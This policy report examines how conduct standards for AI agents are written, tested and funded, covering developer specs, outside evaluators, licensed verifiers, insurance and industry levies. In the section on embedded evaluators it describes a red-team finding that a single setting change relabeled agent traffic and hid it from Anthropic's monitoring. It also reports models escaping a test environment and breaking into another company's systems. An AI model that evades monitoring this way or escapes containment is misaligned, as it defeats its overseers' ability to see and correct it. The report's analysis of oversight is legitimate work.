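# Funding AI agent conduct standards through industry levies and public bodies

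## Who writes, tests and pays for rules on AI agent conduct today

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or running code. Businesses use agents for purchasing, bookkeeping, customer service and programming, and someone will eventually tell an agent to do something it arguably shouldn't. A conduct standard is a written rule for how an agent should behave in such cases, including which instructions it should refuse. Developers, the companies that train AI models and sell access to them, write most of the conduct standards now in use. Their income comes from customers, the businesses and people who pay to use agents. Researchers and at least one developer have started to ask whether insurers, a compulsory industry levy or government budgets could pay for writing and testing these standards.

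Suppose a manufacturer buys its supplies through an AI agent. An invoice arrives on 8 January, and the finance manager tells the agent to backdate it to 30 December so that the cost falls into last year's accounts. This might be fraud, since a false date can move taxable profit from one year to another. It might also be a clumsy attempt at ordinary bookkeeping. If the goods arrived in December, an accountant would normally book the cost to December through an accrual (an entry for a cost incurred before the bill arrives) and leave the invoice date unchanged. Whoever writes the rule must decide whether the agent should refuse, ask what the date is for, propose the accrual, or comply and leave a note for the auditors.

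Whatever the agent does, one can ask who wrote the rule behind it, who tested whether the agent keeps to the rule, and who paid for each. The money moves in three separate payments:

- The product payment runs from the customer to the developer. The manufacturer pays for the agent.
- The test payment runs from the developer to a checker, meaning whoever tests or audits a product or company against a standard.
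- The standards payment runs from some funder to the body that writes the rule. When a developer writes its own rule, this is just staff salaries.

One worry about today's arrangement is that developers rely on customers to pay for their agents. If enough customers switch to agents that backdate documents without objecting, a developer has reason to loosen its rule on backdating and to prefer a checker who won't look closely at it. People disagree about how much customers want agents that never refuse, because a refusal can block lawful work, but an agent that will do anything can land its owner in court.

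One party can choose the checker while another pays. A foundation can pay for a test that the developer arranged with an evaluator it chose, and a regulator could pick the checker and bill the developer. When the checked party both chooses and pays, the arrangement is called checked-party-pays. In credit rating it is called issuer-pays, because the company that issues a bond hires the agency that rates it.

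### Where the rules come from

The rule that applies to the invoice most likely comes from a document that the developer wrote about its own models. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic published a long new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the business that deploys the model, and the business's instructions above the individual user's. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat the deploying business somewhat like an employer, following reasonable instructions without asking for reasons but giving less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Under either document, an agent should decline to help deceive the tax office. But both rely heavily on general principles, so how an agent handles the more ambiguous version of the request depends on the judgment the model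 learned in training.

The developers' staff write these documents, and the developers pay for the work from revenue and investors' money. A developer can revise its document whenever it likes. Publication helps outsiders who want to test an agent, because they at least know what the developer intended.

Taxpayers fund a different kind of work, mainly on measurement and security. In February 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards institute, described draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had released for public comment. That same month, CAISI opened an initiative on agent standards, concerned mainly with security, the identity of agents and how they connect to other systems. This work is only indirectly relevant to the invoice. Good identity standards could help establish that the instruction came from the finance manager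 and not from a hacker's email, but they don't cover whether an agent should refuse a genuine instruction from the manager. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also reported that an international network of government institutes has completed a first best-practice guide, which supports outside evaluators and should make their results easier to compare.

Developers also pool money for industry bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, which is funded by its member developers, published *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how leading developers use outside testers for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The Forum presented it as an account of what members do or have considered, since prescribed standards did not exist. The Agentic AI Foundation, funded by its corporate members, began work under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. It manages shared protocols for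 connecting agents to tools and data. Such a protocol specifies how the purchasing agent reaches the accounting system, but not which date it enters there.

The nearest thing to an outside conduct standard for agents is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It applies to firms that sell agents, and its requirements include security, safety and reliability. An auditor checks the seller against the requirements, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The certificate can then support an insurance policy against damage the agent does. The seller pays for certification, so this is checked-party-pays, but an insurer also loses money if the test misses something. That incentive may not extend to the invoice with the false date, because insurance commonly excludes losses that the policyholder causes on purpose, and the false date hurts the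 tax office, which holds no policy.

### Who does the testing

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the best available count. It examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, and traced every evaluation cited there to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, leaving roughly 166 run by outside organizations. The same few outside organizations appeared across developers, and some of them took money from developers whose models they were helping to evaluate. Funding for the outside work came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce.

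The map relies on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose. Developers write the system cards, so the count excludes any test a developer left out, whoever ran it. The 68% is a share of evaluations cited, with a quick run of a public benchmark and a month of expert probing each counted once. It doesn't measure how much effort outsiders put in or how much their results influenced a release.

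Some of the undercounted work was probably done by outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessor. In this paper, the fullest survey of the field, they estimate that only a few hundred people at specialist nonprofits and government institutes work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI (systems within about a year of the best). Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for testing, and developers often cut this to days. They also face low rate limits and sometimes model updates halfway through a test. Almost every engagement relies on a confidential contract that the two sides negotiated from scratch.

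The subject matter is narrower still. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers do give outsiders access to non-public information, the assessments concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a companion study at ICML, examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and labor, and found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial. A backdated invoice, an everyday kind of misconduct that a customer commits through an agent, does not clearly belong to either group of topics. If anyone has tested how a given agent handles one, it was most likely the developer.

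Developers also decide when outsiders come in. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the members themselves judge which those are. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. They have a stake in this complaint because they work for evaluation organizations and want a larger role for testing of AI in ordinary business use, but the facts they cite are hardly in dispute.

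### How outside evaluators pay their bills

Brundage and colleagues report that most assessment organizations rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. An article in Tech Policy Press that proposes a pooled fund calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and too small to support an evaluation industry of any size.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and the most prominent of the outside evaluators, refuses cash from AI developers for its services but accepts tokens, meaning free use of their models, for research. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a polemical newsletter essay, argues that this does not make METR independent, because tokens are the developers' main product and worth a great deal of money. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The money for that program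 came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers hold investments in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic can stop working with it at any time.

Nobody can test a model without running it, so free tokens look more like a sample handed to a laboratory than a fee, although a developer that can stop the supply does have leverage. The chain of grants is indirect, and Gyges admits to having no proof for the suspicion that the RAND money was meant for METR from the start. The point about revocable access is much harder to answer, because it applies even if the developer pays the evaluator nothing. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, make the same point more mildly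 when they say that an evaluator who needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model has a reason to go easy on this one.

Evaluators have tried to set some rules for themselves. Eight organizations, including METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Its first statement, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these conditions as covering access to models, contingent compensation (pay that depends on what the evaluator finds) and recusal of people with conflicts of interest.

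Conditions like these address the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a fee that depends on a passing grade. But even with a fixed fee, an evaluator has an incentive to please the developer, who can hire someone else next year. AEF-1 is also a standard that evaluators adopted for themselves, and no regulator backs it. Public rules on evaluator independence are at an early stage. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

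### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft voiced general support.

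In an earlier trial run in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The system monitored only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitoring entirely. Someone querying the model from outside probably would not have found this flaw. In a second trial run in July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned two days on site and spent six, but they still could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

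The first evaluator Anthropic named after its September commitment was Accenture, the consulting firm. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), dated 18 September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack new models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, highlighted a passage in which Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better than its own. Anthropic is paying directly because neither exists yet.

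Stanciuc also reported that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. Under an earlier commercial partnership, Anthropic and Accenture had set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. So Accenture pays Anthropic for its product, Anthropic pays Accenture for testing, and Accenture also earns fees from deploying Claude at other companies. Accenture could easily have installed the manufacturer's purchasing agent. Financial auditing has a precedent for such mixed roles, which Brundage and colleagues use as a warning. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for the audit.

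The comparison is limited because Accenture's yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so $1 billion over five years would not make it dependent on Anthropic in the way a small evaluator might be. The commercial alliance is probably the greater problem, since a harsh report on Claude would criticize something Accenture sells.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria for evaluators. One is independence, which means that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. By then Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Comparing METR with Accenture helps distinguish the power to choose an evaluator from the power to pay it, because Anthropic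 chose both but pays only one of them in cash.

### The dispute over publishing

News reports of the METR arrangement differed on how freely the six evaluators could publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that they could publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

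METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, showed that both accounts were right. METR assessed how far AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, in order to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

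Redaction had been less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Deeper access may partly explain the difference, since an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out. The topic also matters, because details of how a leading developer speeds up its own research are especially valuable to competitors.

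Charnock and colleagues had proposed that in this situation the developer should have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator should keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. METR's November report meets the last of these conditions, but only METR and Anthropic can judge whether the redactions were narrow. Kalkar and colleagues think tensions over publication threaten the independence of embedded evaluation, and they worry more generally that testing on the developers' terms will come to seem normal.

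In this episode, Anthropic's power to redact came from the terms of access rather than from funding, since METR takes no cash from Anthropic. A new source of money would not change that power unless the terms changed too. Tests of ordinary agent conduct may be less prone to this problem. A report that an agent backdated invoices in 40 of 100 trials, for example, would reveal very little about how the developer trained it, and a checker could run such trials on the product that any customer can buy.

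### Who else could pay

In a short appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can decay into rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, and that auditors may favor their clients without realizing it. They list other possible sources of payment: insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors, and an industry-wide levy managed by either an industry body or an independent entity. These sources could also be combined.

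The paper singles out insurers and regulators because, it argues, both care more about an accurate picture of risk than about pleasing a client. Two of its authors work for the company behind AIUC-1, which has an obvious interest in the insurance route. That doesn't make the argument for insurance wrong, but the argument assumes that the insurer would bear the loss, which is doubtful in the invoice case. The paper adds that even a small levy could support a substantial expansion of AI auditing.

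The invoice example also shows a problem with having business users pay for checks on agents. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system will pay for an honest test because it wants to know if the system fails. But the manufacturer in the example is asking for the false date, so if it paid for the checking, it would push for a compliant agent through the checker instead. A levy or a public pool would at least make the checker somewhat more independent of that customer, provided that neither the customer nor the developer chooses the checker.

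In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors under public oversight. They doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for and inspects the auditors of US public companies. Others would license private checkers, as several US states have begun to do, or leave the testing to government institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend a model for who should pay. It found little empirical evidence on how the alternatives perform and calls for research before anyone commits to one.

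## The case for letting developers or insurers pay licensed private checkers

Under the most fully developed proposals for checking AI developers, the developers would pay the checkers. Supporters expect the risk of losing a government license to offset the checkers' incentive to please the developers who pay them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the idea regulatory markets. Governments would license private regulators and hold them to account for safety, and developers would have to buy oversight from them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version called private governance and compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned that version into model legislation, in which the licensed bodies are called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

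Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets the safety outcomes, licensed expert bodies compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in for a trusted signal and a clearer legal position. Fathom is funded by philanthropy and refuses corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial stake in who pays for verification.

In the case of the backdated invoice, a legislature might require that agents sold for bookkeeping very rarely help anyone falsify a financial record, and leave open how to measure that. One IVO could test an agent on a thousand staged bookkeeping requests, some fraudulent and some merely clumsy, and count its mistakes on each kind. A rival could sample logs from real customers. If agents certified by one IVO kept turning up in fraud cases, the state would revoke that IVO's license.

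Supporters of private verification doubt that an agency would write a good test itself. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of IVOs, summarizes their reasons fairly. They argue that legislators and officials understand frontier systems less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in advance fall behind as the technology changes. Private verifiers work closer to the technology, and a verifier with outdated methods can lose clients to a better one.

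The point about speed has some historical support. Congress debated cybersecurity bills from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed only narrow ones, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Over that period, companies' security practices depended largely on their insurers' demands. The model also spares taxpayers most of the cost and puts it on the firms that create the risk. And a license should be worth more to a checker than any one client, because a checker that loses its license loses all its clients.

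### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, would put much of this into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duty to bring in outsiders would depend on the developer's size over the previous 36 months.

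| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit and ongoing assessment by an IVO |

Every large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. The IVO judges whether the framework and the practices behind it are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

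An IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer can't withhold an unfavorable one. The developer has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to state whether they are adequate. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

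The bill itself sets the financial rules for auditors. A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would bar it from auditing Anthropic.

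The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them. The rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources and how they earn revenue, and to check whether their staff and leaders are independent of the AI industry.

The Under Secretary can grant a license only after finding that the applicant has demonstrated this independence and that every element of its plan is adequate. The applicant writes the plan, including the benchmarks and methods it will use. The tester would therefore choose much of the standard under this bill, subject to the Under Secretary's approval, even though Fathom describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities.

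An IVO would lose its license for a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, or methods that technology has made obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if models the IVO verified turn out to fall short on catastrophic risk, unless the IVO reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is clever because it gives an IVO a selfish reason to report problems in writing.

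Still, the developer ordinarily picks its checker. The bill requires developers to "retain" both the auditor and the IVO, and it provides no public money to pay either. It comes closest to assigning a checker by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding. The Under Secretary can direct such an order to a licensed IVO, so a second opinion could come from a body the developer didn't choose. The bill does not specify who would pay for it.

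Large developers would also pay the government a fee, but only enough to run the registration system, where they file their addresses, owners and contacts. The fee wouldn't cover licensing IVOs, reading their reports or carrying out the assessments, so it is much narrower than the levy New York puts on developers.

The bill's drafters evidently saw that independence could be a problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number and capacity of IVOs, any threats to their independence from the industry, and possible remedies, but it could only recommend changes.

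The bill covers some conduct by agents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The invoice would not qualify, because a manager gave the order and the sums are small.

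### What the states have enacted

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit on catastrophic risk every year from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. It's hard to see how an auditor could be wholly independent of a company that pays its fee, so the phrase is presumably meant to rule out shareholdings and side business.

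Connecticut's May 2026 law sets up a voluntary pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk and harm standards that the state sets. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, but the result doesn't fully shield it from liability. Of the three states' laws, this one is closest to Hadfield's design. It could in principle apply to a bookkeeping agent, because it covers systems in use and isn't limited to catastrophes.

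California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The AI Frontiers essay incorrectly reported that the bill failed in this year's session. The error may stem from the removal of a liability shield from the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an earlier version would have given the developer of a certified model a presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care, but lawmakers dropped that provision.

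The version California enacted is modest. By the start of 2028, a state agency must work out how to designate IVOs, with help from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire an IVO, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm. An IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", provided the payment doesn't depend on the result, which rules out the crudest form of bribery. The law also requires funding changes that bear on independence to be reported.

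The FRONTIER Act would override some of this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the statutes the act's preemption clause targets. The clause would not affect state rules on how businesses deploy and use AI, so a state could probably still regulate bookkeeping agents.

### Anthropic's proposal and the charge of capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined federal legislation built on five principles, which include embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing. It also listed steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken to start following the framework. Those steps imply that developers would, at least at first, choose the outside testers and pay most of the cost. Anthropic chose its own embedded evaluators and pays Accenture, though it has said it would prefer pooled or government money.

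David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios article "AI leaders beg". Capture happens when a regulator or checker comes to serve the firms it oversees. The usual worry is that a leading company will ask for rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. That persistence doesn't answer the accusation. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds offer a better reply, at least for that bill. A start-up with $40 million in revenue over three years would need neither an audit nor an IVO assessment, so the cost would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

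Developers can also capture oversight by setting its agenda, and thresholds do not prevent this. Kalkar and colleagues point to a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which government would act only on imminent catastrophic risks. They argue that focusing on catastrophe favors an agenda that developers defined, at the expense of smaller harms that are already common. An IVO whose compulsory work covers only bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control will hire for those subjects and may never check how a purchasing agent handles dates.

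Others object to who is making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with the September essay that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Sacks's complaint is about leading companies using government and Karpf's is about their doing without it, but both could be made against a system in which developers choose and pay licensed checkers.

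### Developers hiring their own referees

The AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most direct case against the IVO model. If developers select and pay the bodies that certify them, those bodies have a financial reason to be lenient. Field evidence from other kinds of auditing supports this concern. Competition could make the problem worse because developers may prefer cheap and friendly licensed IVOs, though supporters expect IVOs to compete on the quality of their methods.

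Supporters answer that a lax IVO could lose its license, but the strength of this deterrent depends heavily on how many clients the IVO has. Suppose a harsh report carries a 20% risk of losing the client. For an IVO with 50 clients paying equal fees, the expected loss from an honest report is a fifth of one client's fees, while a lax report puts the fees from all 50 at risk. Honesty is the better financial choice if a lax report raises the chance of losing the license by more than 0.4 percentage points. For an IVO with two clients, the threshold is 10 points. These numbers are invented, but few companies have spent $10 billion on AI development in three years, so the IVOs that serve them would have closer to two clients than 50.

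The chance that careless checking will be detected also matters. If an agent certified for bookkeeping helps with fraud, cases will turn up fairly soon, but a body that checks protections against engineered pandemics could be careless for a decade without a visible failure. The Under Secretary could still discover the carelessness by reading unredacted reports or ordering a repeat assessment, and those powers probably matter more than the rule on failed models. But using them requires a government office with enough expertise to recognize a poor assessment, and the case for IVOs began from the premise that government lacks that expertise.

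The FRONTIER Act also weakens the discipline that lawsuits could impose. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, except where its willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The civil penalties for breaking the verification rules fall on developers. Without immunity, a small evaluator couldn't survive a single billion-dollar claim and might never enter the market. But the immunity leaves the license as almost the only check on an IVO's conduct.

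### Putting the insurer's money at stake

The essay instead proposes mandatory liability insurance. Developers would have to carry cover for harm their systems cause. They would still pay, through their premiums, but insurers would decide how closely to check the systems and would pay claims from their own capital if poor checks led them to misjudge the risk.

Suppose a developer must carry $20 million of cover for losses its purchasing agent causes to other people. The insurer first estimates a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so it expects to pay out $400,000 a year and charges somewhat more than that. Then its testers find that the agent pays forged invoices whenever the email looks official. The insurer raises its estimate to 5%, or $1 million a year. It can charge more, refuse the business, or cover the agent only if someone confirms payments to new accounts by phone.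 If the calls cost $100,000 a year and bring the premium back down by $600,000, the developer will make them. The insurer doesn't gain from a test that makes the agent look safer than it is, because it would then charge too little.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the best defense of insurers in this role. Trout works for the company behind AIUC-1 but finished the underlying research before joining. Insurers have done similar work with earlier technologies. Property insurers funded standards for electrical equipment, and car insurers funded crash ratings. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents would occur about once every 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated once every 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, despite having very little data.

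The standard objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Trout accepts this but argues that insurance can still reduce harm where firms were already taking too little care. Trout thinks frontier developers do so because they are racing each other, their rivals share the benefits of their safety research, and a big enough disaster would bankrupt them before they had paid for the damage. A cautious insurer with its own capital at risk would push them to take more care.

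Trout also points out that insurers lose money on claims, which are not the same as harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing findings with the victim company, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. A similar incentive could affect conduct standards for agents. If an agent complies with a doubtful instruction but leaves a note for the auditors, the note could also help someone suing the policyholder, so an insurer might well prefer an agent that leaves no notes. Trout proposes addressing this through public policy, with disclosure rules and clearer assignment of liability, so that hiding an incident is no longer profitable.

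Insurance would do little about the backdated invoice, because the harm is deliberate. It is best suited to cases where an agent accidentally harms someone who can sue, such as a supplier whose payment went to a fraudster.

### Insurers are backing away

The larger problem is that many insurers don't want this business. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Most existing policies still cover AI by default, because insurers wrote them before generative AI spread, so the exclusions will take effect as customers renew.

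Some insurers are moving the other way. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. These products work much as the theory predicts, but the amounts covered are small. Specialist cover is limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI can reportedly buy only about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

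CSIS attributes insurers' reluctance to generative AI's failure to meet three basic requirements of insurability. Insurers can't put an upper limit on the worst loss, they lack data on how often losses happen, and they can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. They also fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, which would undermine their usual practice of spreading risk across unrelated customers.

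Trout thinks the missing data is a weak excuse. Testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor, and cyber insurers now scan their customers' defenses continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. CSIS is less optimistic about the cyber precedent. It says that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification insurers needed to improve security as well as price it. Both could be partly right, since the scanning Trout describes is recent, but 20 years would be a long time to wait for a similar market for AI agents.

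A legal mandate would require developers to buy cover but would not by itself require anyone to sell it. If insurers declined, the mandate would effectively ban the uninsured product unless lawmakers relented. Lawmakers could also set the required amount low enough for the market to supply, but insurers would then have no financial reason to care about damage beyond their liability. An insurer liable for up to $50 million would care how likely a serious accident is, but not whether it costs $50 million or $50 billion. The FRONTIER Act counts damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, 20 times the largest specialist limit.

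CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, like the one for nuclear accidents, and that governments license IVOs so that insurers can learn what they are insuring. The backstop would bring insurers back but shift the worst part of the risk to taxpayers. The IVOs would help only if their reports were honest, which may depend on who hires them. An insurer would have good reason to want the truth from an IVO it hired itself, but if it accepted whatever certificate the developer supplied, it would be relying on an IVO hired by the developer.

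Large developers could also avoid outside insurers by setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their own parent company, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A captive puts the developer's money at stake but adds no independent judgment. Trout would rather have AI companies form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. Each company would pay according to its risk and activity, and each would want the others inspected because all would share the losses. No single company would control the board, but with so few large developers, two or three acting together might.

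If no mutual insurer forms, Trout suggests that government could require insurance for catastrophic risks and more or less force insurers to supply it through a single joint company. Premiums would be higher and relations less friendly than with a mutual, but developers would have to pay into a common pool, so one that disliked the inspectors couldn't switch to a more lenient insurer.

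## The case for a compulsory industry levy

A levy is a compulsory charge on the firms in an industry, divided among them by a formula and spent on a common purpose. Like the joint insurance company that Trout suggests as a last resort, it would stop developers from leaving a strict inspector for a lenient one. It also wouldn't require anyone to price risks that many insurers would rather not cover.

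If funding is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a standard can stop contributing to the body that wrote it, and a developer that likes the standard can leave the others to pay. To get around both problems in accounting, the United States has used a levy since 2003 to fund the PCAOB, the board that Brundage and colleagues want to imitate for AI.

### Why Congress created the PCAOB

Until 2002, American accountants mostly supervised themselves. Audit firms reviewed one another's work, and a Public Oversight Board, which the profession had set up in 1977, was supposed to oversee the system. After Enron collapsed, the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs held ten hearings on what had gone wrong. Its report, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), quotes a former chairman of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, who called the profession's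 arrangements "extensive, Byzantine, and insufficient" and its disciplinary process slow and ineffective. The Public Oversight Board had voted in January 2002 to disband. Twenty witnesses told the committee that auditors needed a strong overseer, and several insisted that only a statute could give it enough authority.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July. Under the act, the SEC (the federal securities regulator) appoints the PCAOB's five full-time members, who may not take money from accounting firms apart from ordinary retirement payments. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years, and it can bar a firm from auditing public companies.

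### How the accounting support fee works

Section 109 of the act funds this through an annual "accounting support fee". The board draws up its own budget, but the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee. The process can take around ten months. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the board sent an outline of its plans in March 2025, received guidance, submitted a preliminary budget and got the SEC's response in November. It adopted the budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

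The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million and the fee is $306.0 million, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. Public companies pay $280.3 million of the fee, and brokers and dealers pay $25.7 million. The fee is lower than the budget partly because the law first subtracts what audit firms pay to register, and because money left over from one year reduces the next year's bill. The SEC used its power of approval to cut this budget by 9.4%, after Congress had dropped a plan to fold the board into the SEC, as CFO Dive (2026) reported.

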